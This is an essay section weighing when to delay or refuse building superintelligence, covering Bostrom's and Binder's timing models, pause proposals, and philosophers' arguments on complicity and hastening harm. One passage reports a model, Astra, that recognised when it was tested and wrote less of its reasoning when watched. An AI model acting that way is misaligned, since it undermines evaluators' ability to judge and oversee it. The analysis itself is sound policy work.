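The fourth premise of the argument against refusing is that refusing has downsides. The most detailed models of these downsides are about superintelligent AI, which might kill everyone soon after its launch but might also cure diseases and protect people from other dangers. In these models, each year of safety research makes the launch less risky, but people may die of other causes while they wait.

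### Waiting for humanity's sake

The simplest rule comes from a 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls minimalist. It counts only whether humanity survives. Let *b* be the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity, *p*₀ the chance that launching today would do so, and *s* the yearly rate at which safety research cuts that risk. If humanity waits *t* years and then launches, its chance of surviving both dangers is

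e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*st*)).

Suppose the launch risk has already fallen to *p*. Another year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by about *sp*. But there is also a chance *b* that humanity dies out during the year and loses the 1 − *p* chance of success it already had. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *sp* is greater than *b*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > *b*/(*b* + *s*).

If *b* is 0.1 per cent and *s* is 10 per cent, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year reaches that level in about 38 years. If *b* is instead about 0.001 per cent, the annual total of Ord's figures for natural disasters and nuclear war, the wait is about 80 years.

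If *b* never falls to zero, humanity should eventually launch the machine no matter how dangerous it is, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy humanity. This assumes that a successful launch would permanently end every other danger.

A government may care more about its own survival than humanity's. If it fears nuclear war and puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent, it would launch advanced AI once the launch risk fell to about 9 per cent, long before humanity should. A new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12 to 8 per cent, the government would launch immediately. In the model, ordinary research would have brought the risk down to the government's threshold in about three years. The technique therefore does harm only if something better would have happened in those three years, such as an agreement between governments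 to wait.

### Waiting for the sake of people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people now alive the longest and best lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette.

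His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which requires *x* to be below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

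The second model adds the option of waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live another

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁ years.

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see a successful launch, multiplied by 1,400 years. Bostrom finds the delay that makes the total largest:

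*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's rule, with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. The first is 2.5 per cent and the second 0.1 per cent. If safety research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, the two rules give these delays:

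| Launch risk today | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

The launch risk at the end of the wait is about 19 per cent in the middle column, except where it starts lower, and about 1 per cent in the right-hand one. Here are the results of three possible delays from a starting risk of 50 per cent:

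| Delay | Humanity's chance of survival | Life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 years |
| 9 years | 81% | 910 years |
| 38 years | 95% | 565 years |

The 38-year delay is the best of the three for humanity but the worst for people now alive, about 60 per cent of whom would die before the launch. On average, an immediate launch with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone would be better for them.

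The same conflict arises for the laboratory. Suppose its machine has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and its refusal delays the launch by ten years, during which research lowers the risk to 3.5 per cent. Humanity's chance of survival rises from 90 to about 96 per cent, but the life expectancy of people now alive falls from 1,260 years to about 1,060. Refusing has a drawback in both models, but the benefit outweighs it only in Binder's.

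Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay for people now alive is nine years if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, but only four if it cuts the risk by half each year, because the risk soon becomes small. If research cuts the risk by just 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces it so little that launching at once is better.

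Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. These are the results when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year:

| Assumptions | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | 7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1 year | 8 years |

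Discounting favours a longer wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, so they count for little, while the next few decades count almost in full. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can instead favour launching sooner.

Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this by valuing each additional year of life less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This makes the best delays about a year longer.

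The average also hides differences in how long a delay is best for each person. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay in the basic model is about four months for someone who expects to live ten more years and about 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay.

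### Building the machine before waiting

The basic model assumes that safety research is equally productive in every year. Bostrom thinks it would go much faster once the machine existed, because researchers could test the machine and use it in their work. After a few months or years, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow again.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent when the machine is ready. Research then cuts it at a rate of 90 per cent a year for four months, 50 per cent a year for the next twelve, and 10 per cent a year after that. With the basic model's death rates, the best pause is 16 months, which lowers the launch risk to just under 5 per cent. If research instead cuts the risk at a steady 10 per cent a year, the best pause is eight months and hardly reduces the risk.

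Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, even speeding up development is worthwhile, because the productive period then starts sooner. His advice counts against the laboratory's refusal to build the machine, but supports refusing to launch it straight away.

The advice assumes that the laboratory can keep a finished machine under control. Once the machine is built, thieves might steal it or it might escape during testing. Bostrom also expects systems close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. He treats this as a reason to keep the pause short, but it is also a reason not to hurry towards the point where the pause begins.

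### Learning while waiting

Researchers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous the machine already is. In another of Bostrom's models, the launch risk is unknown when the machine is first ready, and is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. From time to time researchers run a test, which the machine fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A machine with a 20 per cent risk, for example, passes four times out of five.

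Even one such test can be very informative. Before the test, the average risk is 50 per cent. If researchers run it immediately, the average falls to about 20 per cent if the machine passes and rises to about 80 per cent if it fails. In the basic model, people who had to choose a date without a test would wait nine years. With the test, they would wait about six months after a pass and 14 years after a failure, and their life expectancy would rise from about 910 to 970 years.

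The best plan is a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. A ten-year moratorium that could not be shortened or extended would waste much of what people learned during it.

However, the test has to distinguish safe machines from dangerous ones. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If a dangerous machine behaves well only because it recognises the test, passing is weak evidence of how it will behave after the launch.

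Developers must also be willing to act on the results. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. In the example above, a laboratory that would launch after either result gains nothing from the test.

### Objections to Bostrom's models

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He adds that the models include people's well-being but leave out most of what people want. Many people want humanity to continue after them, and he thinks the average person would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe.

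Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers, and he expects such wishes to roughly cancel out. But this covers only people who already exist. In online discussion of the paper, he said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated view, though a part worth studying separately. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations.

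Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One critic supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19.

Another critic objected to the 97 per cent threshold because the calculation treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, yet the first seems worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from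 letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same.

In the models, death is also the worst possible result. Several critics worry that a superintelligence could instead keep people alive in misery, or give a few rulers permanent power over everyone else. If the harm from a failed launch equalled the benefit from a successful one, the launch threshold in the basic model would fall from 19 to 9 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay would then be 16 years.

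Others object that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer, since ordinary medical research might slow ageing. Bostrom agrees that slower ageing would greatly lengthen the best delay. In his example, a treatment cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, so waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. A laboratory that refuses to build superintelligence could therefore reduce the number of people who die during the delay by funding research on ageing.

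Häggström also thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper as advice to hurry, and that Bostrom can then answer critics by saying he only explored one point of view. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But its abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which many readers will remember better than the disclaimer.

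### How a delay can go wrong

In these models, people choose a launch date and nothing else changes. Real delays have side effects, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen.

One risk of a pause is a surge of progress when it ends, caused by a hardware overhang or by better algorithms developed in the meantime. People would then have had no chance to get used to AI systems of intermediate power. Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent, and five years of safety research would lower it to about 12 per cent. A surge that made the launch 1.7 times as dangerous would cancel that gain. In an extreme case, the pause could last until ordinary home computers can run a superintelligence, and nobody could then control who builds one. Limiting computing power as well as training would make a surge less likely.

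A second problem is that people may keep extending a delay. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each moment she would rather wait a little longer, and she may never get in. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting, each successive group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch again. Competition between developers would probably prevent repeated postponement, so he worries about it more if a single company or an international body makes the decision.

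The risk that a delay becomes permanent matters most when the delay brings little benefit. If the starting risk from AI is 50 per cent, a nine-year delay raises the life expectancy of people now alive from 700 to 910 years. The delay would still be worthwhile with a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanent, which would leave them with 40 years each. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months and adds less than a year of life expectancy, so even a one in a thousand chance of permanence would outweigh the benefit. A permanent halt is less alarming for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, because at a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average without advanced AI.

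Development may also move to less careful places. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the common fear that Chinese companies would take the lead if American ones slowed down. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely behind American companies. They do this by learning from American models, copying methods that have already worked and reading published research. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese ones would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

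These estimates weaken the displacement objection, though they cover only which country is ahead, not which is more careful. They also suggest that one country could gain little time by using up its lead. If research reduced the risk by a steady 10 per cent a year, six and a half months of it would lower a 20 per cent launch risk only to about 19 per cent. At the faster rates in the earlier example, a pause of the same length just after the machine was ready would lower it to 8 per cent.

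### Could a later failure be worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that postponing an AI failure could make it more destructive. They begin with a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because she would then break a few bones instead of dying.

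Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not take such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

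Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and that near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would do more damage.

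Others propose limiting the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues think this would help with ordinary accidents but would face the same difficulties as prevention if the system were powerful enough.

The third reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack kills 30,000 instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village. They doubt that AI is so simple, because a small early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one.

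The most plausible part of their case is that if safety work prevents every minor accident, people may trust AI more than they should and be unprepared for the first serious failure. But people don't reliably learn the right lesson from small disasters, and someone who allows one to happen is responsible for its victims.

The argument is weaker against a delay than against safety measures, because chalk helps the climber go higher, while a pause keeps her where she is. It applies to a delay only if the delay leads to more powerful AI, as it would if computers became cheaper in the meantime and caused a surge afterwards. The machine that arrives ten years later might be more powerful than the one the laboratory could build now, and its failure would then do more damage. But it could hardly do more damage if the present machine could already kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban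 on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

### Proposals to slow AI

Current proposals differ in whether they set a time limit and in how the time would be used. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider superintelligence almost certain to kill everyone, propose the longest delay. According to Bostrom, they want a treaty with no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after people with genetically enhanced intelligence have found a safe way to do it. The shortest proposed delay is for the leading company to use its lead of a few months for extra safety work. Bostrom finds this pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

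A government moratorium could last longer, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, or to push development into the military if it exempted national security. A rule that allows a launch once the system meets safety standards would in theory be better than a ban, but he expects precise standards would be hard to write.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The signatories believe that this automation could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They want the option to "buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They don't call for an immediate pause or specify how long a delay should last.

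Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports on a letter signed by staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Even developers who all want a delay may be unable to agree on one if they can't check that the others have slowed down too.

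Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September, calling on AI companies to slow down. The heads of some other large AI companies supported him, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) describes his aim as giving safety research and independent evaluation enough time to catch up with what AI can do. That is closer to a condition than a date, but it leaves open how anyone would know when the research and evaluation had caught up.

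Amodei has since published a second essay, which sets out five principles as a minimum for AI legislation. In passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. If so, a short delay might achieve a lot. Zvi doubts that the practices Anthropic considers responsible are anywhere near good enough, and objects that the company is still racing to build superintelligence while it tries to set an example.

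Slowing development would not take away the AI systems people already use, and Rodriguez stresses that businesses and scientists could keep finding new uses for them. The National even argues that a slowdown would help businesses. It cites a survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose, and research finding that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025. Companies with so much left to learn about their existing tools would lose little by waiting for better ones. This reduces the economic cost of a delay, but not the number of deaths in Bostrom's models, where patients die waiting for cures that present systems cannot provide.

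Estimates of how much risk a year of delay would remove are still guesses. In online debates, one supporter of a pause guessed that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk from AI, and another that five years would lower it by about 10 percentage points. If the risk is now 20 per cent, both guesses come to about two percentage points a year. In Bostrom's basic model, a pause at that rate almost exactly breaks even. People now alive could expect to live 1,120 years if AI were launched immediately, and about 1,117 if it were launched after five years at a risk of 10 per cent. In Binder's model, a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes just 0.08 percentage points of risk, so the same pause would remove about 25 times as much as it needs to.

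People in these debates have also estimated how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept to avoid a year's delay. Their answers range from 0.002 to about 1 percentage point. The lowest comes from someone who cares mainly about the far future and sets aside the other dangers of waiting. Someone else reaches the highest by inferring people's priorities from their spending, noting that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing human extinction.

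## Whether to refuse when someone else will go ahead

The fifth premise of the argument against refusing is that only the difference an act makes to outcomes counts for or against it. Philosophers often test this premise with the case of George, a chemist Bernard Williams invented for *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart.

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably speed up the work.

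### What a utilitarian would tell George

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Williams thinks they must tell George to take the job, and must regard the answer as obvious, because if George took it, his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. George's case differs from the laboratory's because his refusal would bring the danger sooner.

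Williams argues that a strict utilitarian should not count George's guilt about the work as a reason to refuse the job, because if taking the job is right, the guilt rests on a mistake. Otherwise utilitarians would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority, and might end up in favour of expelling the minority.

Utilitarians could also point to the example George sets. Williams doubts that it matters, since hardly anyone is watching George. A large company's refusal is far more public, so its example could matter much more.

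The utilitarian answer changes if George's rival would work more slowly than he would. Suppose the weapons will kill an average of 12 people a year from the day they are ready until they are destroyed under a treaty on a fixed date.

| When the weapons arrive if George refuses | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Two years sooner | 24 more |
| At the same time | No change |
| A month later | 1 fewer |
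| A year later | 12 fewer |
| Ten years later | 120 fewer |

In the first two rows, refusing saves nobody and hurts George's family, so a utilitarian would tell him to take the job. A month's delay saves one life, which the utilitarian would have to weigh against years of hardship for his children. If the delay is a year or a decade, the utilitarian would tell him to refuse. This assumes that a later start would not also postpone the treaty.

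### Williams's objection

According to Williams, utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He calls this negative responsibility. This view excludes the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

Williams illustrates this with a traveller called Jim, who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams accepts that the deaths would then be, in some sense, an outcome of Jim's refusal, but denies that Jim would have made them happen. If the captain said that Jim's refusal left him no alternative, he would be lying. Likewise, if the laboratory refuses and a rival builds the technology, the rival is carrying out its own plans.

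Williams's deeper objection is about integrity. Opposition to these weapons may be one of the things George's life is about. A utilitarian asks him to treat it as one preference among many, and to drop it because his rival's enthusiasm for weapons has changed which choice has the better consequences. George's decisions would then depend more on his rival's aims than on his own.

Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He doesn't claim that integrity settles such cases by itself, or that rejecting utilitarianism commits anyone to rules that hold whatever the consequences, so the number of deaths can still matter. On his view, George could refuse even if refusing brought the weapons forward a little. If it brought them forward enough to kill thousands more people, George's position would look more like Jim's.

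### Glover's defence of counting consequences

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover notes that people could use George's kind of excuse for almost anything. Somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber, so anyone who takes the job can say that it makes no difference.

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this doesn't help, because the question has to describe the act fully. The act here is accepting a weapons job that somebody equally able would otherwise take. If every qualified biologist did that, the weapons would arrive no sooner than they do now, so asking about everyone leads to the same answer as asking about one biologist.

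Glover thinks consequences should decide, but he also thinks that people who use the excuse that someone else will go ahead often get the consequences wrong. One mistake is to treat a very small harm as no harm. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each villager.

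This principle applies to harms that come by degrees. It doesn't apply to a single vote in an election won by thousands, because that vote doesn't change the result. Research toward a pathogen is more like the beans than the election, even though the first working version either exists or doesn't. If a hundred papers together bring the first working version forward by ten years, each brings it forward by about five weeks on average.

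People who say that someone else will do it also tend to forget the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful work, while the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. A refusal on principle may make weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues. The scientist can also criticise those who do it without looking like a hypocrite.

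Accepting the job has side effects too. George might plan to slow the research by working just hard enough to keep the job. Glover warns that George would have to deceive his employers constantly, and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, when people start selling a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, if a few respected scientists refuse weapons work, others may find it easier to refuse, and the laboratory may eventually struggle to recruit.

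Glover admits that side effects won't always justify refusing. If George is obscure, has a large family and can't find other work, taking the job may have better consequences than refusing it.

Glover also disagrees with Williams about how far to trust moral feelings. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, but has good reason to ignore the feeling. Glover is wary of a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world but not through me. He thinks people who follow it may be keeping their own hands clean while others suffer for it. He says we can admire their character and still think they made the wrong decision.

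That criticism is fair if refusing lets a more dangerous developer take over, but much weaker if refusing delays the technology by ten years, because other people then benefit.

### When every laboratory has the same excuse

People should often consider what others will do anyway. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift, and five are willing. The fifth could instead save ten other people elsewhere on her own. She should go, because the other four will save the miners without her. If she stayed because she counted a fifth of the rescue, or twenty lives, as her own contribution, the ten would die needlessly.

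Parfit thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman affected whether the man died, yet both clearly acted wrongly.

He also defines the set as the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have been harmed. Here, that group is the two gunmen. A passer-by doesn't belong, because including him would make the group larger than necessary.

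Suppose three laboratories will each finish the same pathogen this month, whatever the others do. Each correctly says that refusing alone would be pointless. All three would have to refuse to keep the pathogen from being made, so by Parfit's test they are together responsible for the harm it does.

The laboratory in the running case has a rival that is ten years behind. In the simplified world described earlier, a catastrophe that is certain to happen today would take 405 billion years of life from people now alive, and one that is certain to happen in ten years would take 320 billion. The laboratory could save the difference of 85 billion years by refusing on its own, so it alone is responsible for losing them under Parfit's test. People keep the other 320 billion only if the rival refuses too. But it would be odd to blame the rival for a catastrophe that happened before it had built anything.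 Everyone in Parfit's examples has acted, so the examples don't settle how to treat someone who only would have acted.

#### "We would stop if they did"

Some developers say they are building a dangerous technology only because others are. Two of Parfit's cases help assess this excuse. In the first, one person gives a man poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and a second person, acting independently, kills him painlessly first. Parfit says the two together harm him. In the other case, the second person knows about the poison and causes the man's immediate, painless death only as a side effect of saving someone else. He would have acted differently if the man had not already been dying. Parfit holds only the poisoner responsible in this case.

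A developer that builds only because others do is claiming to be like the second person in the second case. Whether the claim works depends on what the others would do. With two laboratories, A and B, there are three possibilities:

| If the other laboratory refused | Whose refusal would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|
| Both would continue | Only a refusal by both |
| A would stop, but B would continue | B's alone |
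| Both would stop | Either one's alone |

In the second row, A has a good excuse, at least for the part of the harm that it didn't bring forward. But if both laboratories are telling the truth, they are in the third row, where either could have prevented the harm by refusing, so the excuse fails for both.

In practice, neither laboratory may know that the other would stop, or be able to check that it had. Parfit adds that someone who could have persuaded a group to act better should have done so. A laboratory that would stop if its rivals did should therefore at least tell them so and look for a way to prove it. The AI staff who asked for tools for jointly slowing AI research were trying to solve this problem.

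Parfit's test can also be hard to apply when there is no single smallest group. Suppose five laboratories are racing, and the race is dangerous only if at least four take part. Any two could have made it safe by leaving, and there are ten such pairs. Parfit recognises the same difficulty when five people stand on the platform and only four are needed.

A more serious objection is that the test works better for assigning blame than for deciding what to do. If two laboratories are certain to continue, the third saves nobody from the pathogen by stopping. The mine rescue suggests that it should look for somewhere it can make a difference. If its staff could work on vaccines instead, the test and the mine rescue both favour leaving the research. They conflict only if the laboratory has nothing useful to do elsewhere.

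### Hastening and delaying

People also treat bringing an event forward differently from putting it off. *Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987) describes a forest that would have caught fire in May if heavy rain had not fallen in April. Lightning sets it alight in June instead. Nobody would say that the April rain caused the fire, although there would have been no fire in June without it. But people would say that the lightning caused the fire, even if the forest was bound to burn eventually.

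This is a problem for a popular theory of causation, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The theory gives the wrong result in one of the two cases, whether or not a fire in May would have been the same event as the fire in June. If it would have been a different event, the June fire depended on the rain, so the theory implies that the rain caused it. If fires at different dates can be the same event, the theory implies that lightning doesn't cause a fire when it strikes a forest that was bound to burn later.

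Bennett suggests that causing a fire means making something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". By this definition, lightning that makes a fire start sooner causes it, but rain that delays a fire does not.

Later philosophers have proposed deeper explanations. One is that hastening and delaying relate differently to *preventing*. The rain prevented a fire in May, and it sounds strange to say that it also caused one. Another is based on how easily the event could have failed to happen. The forest might never have burned without the lightning, but it would have burned sooner without the rain, so the rain did not make a fire more certain.

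The second explanation fits the laboratory well. If the laboratory builds the technology now, it removes ten years in which someone might have developed a defence or agreed a ban. The catastrophe could more easily have been avoided without its decision, so it is natural to call the laboratory a cause. If the laboratory refuses and a rival causes the catastrophe ten years later, the refusal has not made the catastrophe any more certain.

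In unusual cases, an act that delays an event can still cause it. Bennett imagines a massage that dislodges a blood clot which would have killed the patient within ten minutes, but also starts a process that kills him two hours later. The massage both postpones his death and causes it. A laboratory that abandoned work on a pathogen but gave its notes to a slower rival might similarly both delay the pathogen's development and cause it.

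People are also reluctant to say that someone who delayed a catastrophe prevented it. They might say that a laboratory prevented a catastrophe this year, but "prevented" without a date suggests that the catastrophe never came. This makes a delay sound like a failure, even when it gives billions of people ten more years.

This shows that a developer can cause a catastrophe that would have happened later anyway. It does not prove that hastening an event is wrong, because someone can hasten a reconciliation between friends and deserve credit for causing it.

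### Shortening the life of a dying person

Criminal law treats killing similarly. In 1957 an English doctor, John Bodkin Adams, stood trial for murdering an elderly patient with drugs. The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that intentionally killing her was murder even if it shortened her life by only weeks or months. He also said that a doctor could give proper treatment for pain even if it incidentally shortened the patient's life. The jury acquitted Adams.

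A killer can't defend himself by saying that his victim was about to die. The law could hardly allow this defence because, as Bennett notes, no event kills someone who would otherwise have lived for ever. It also wouldn't help him to show that another gunman was waiting outside to shoot the victim. Similarly, a laboratory that deliberately released a pathogen would have killed its victims, even if another laboratory would have released one ten years later.

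The analogy is weaker for a laboratory that is taking a risk, because Adams's jury had to decide what he intended, and most developers of dangerous technology hope that nobody will die. The law allows people to impose many small risks on others, and courts usually judge whether a risk was reasonable. Showing that a rival would have taken the same risk doesn't show that the risk was reasonable.

The law also classifies some acts differently from Parfit. The attacker who kills the poisoned man a few minutes early legally commits murder. Parfit says this attacker doesn't harm the man, since he spares him a painful death, but acts wrongly because he and the poisoner together harm the man. If the laboratory takes ten years from everyone, rather than a few minutes, it harms them on Parfit's account too.

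### The careful developer

The older chemist's best argument is that George would do less harm than his rival. AI companies often argue similarly that if somebody is going to build a dangerous machine, it should be a careful developer.

The strength of this argument depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a careful laboratory could launch a machine today with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and safety research lowers the risk of any launch by 10 per cent a year. If the laboratory refuses, a less careful developer launches later. The table shows how dangerous that developer's machine would have to be, if launched today, for the laboratory's refusal to make no difference to the chance of catastrophe.

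| Delay from refusing | Replacement's risk if it launched today |
|---|---|
| One month | 10.1% |
| One year | 11.1% |
| Ten years | 28.7% |

The argument for going ahead requires the careful laboratory to be only slightly safer than its replacement if refusing would delay the technology by a month, but nearly three times as safe if the delay would be ten years. If the replacement's risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent today, ten years of research would reduce it to 7 per cent, so refusing is safer. After a one-year delay the risk would still be 18 per cent, so the careful laboratory should go ahead if the only aim is to avoid catastrophe.

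The argument also assumes that the careful developer replaces the less careful one. George can keep his rival out of the laboratory by accepting the only job there, but an industry has room for several developers. If the careful laboratory launches a machine with a 10 per cent risk and its rival still launches one with a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28 per cent, assuming the risks are independent, compared with 20 per cent if only the rival launches. To reduce the overall risk by taking part, the careful laboratory therefore has to stop its rival, protect people from the rival's machine, or make the rival more careful.

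Some ethicists argue that doing something normally wrong becomes easier to justify the more harm a worse replacement would do. But they consider cases where only one person can act and the replacement's behaviour is easy to predict. Developers also have an obvious reason to overestimate their own care, and if five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

An Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable wrote online that the work probably reduces existential risk, but put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake" at around 25 per cent. With those odds, the work is worthwhile on average only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good one. Others in the discussion replied that people who help build a doomsday machine bear some responsibility for it, even if they meant well.

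### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its AI systems become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

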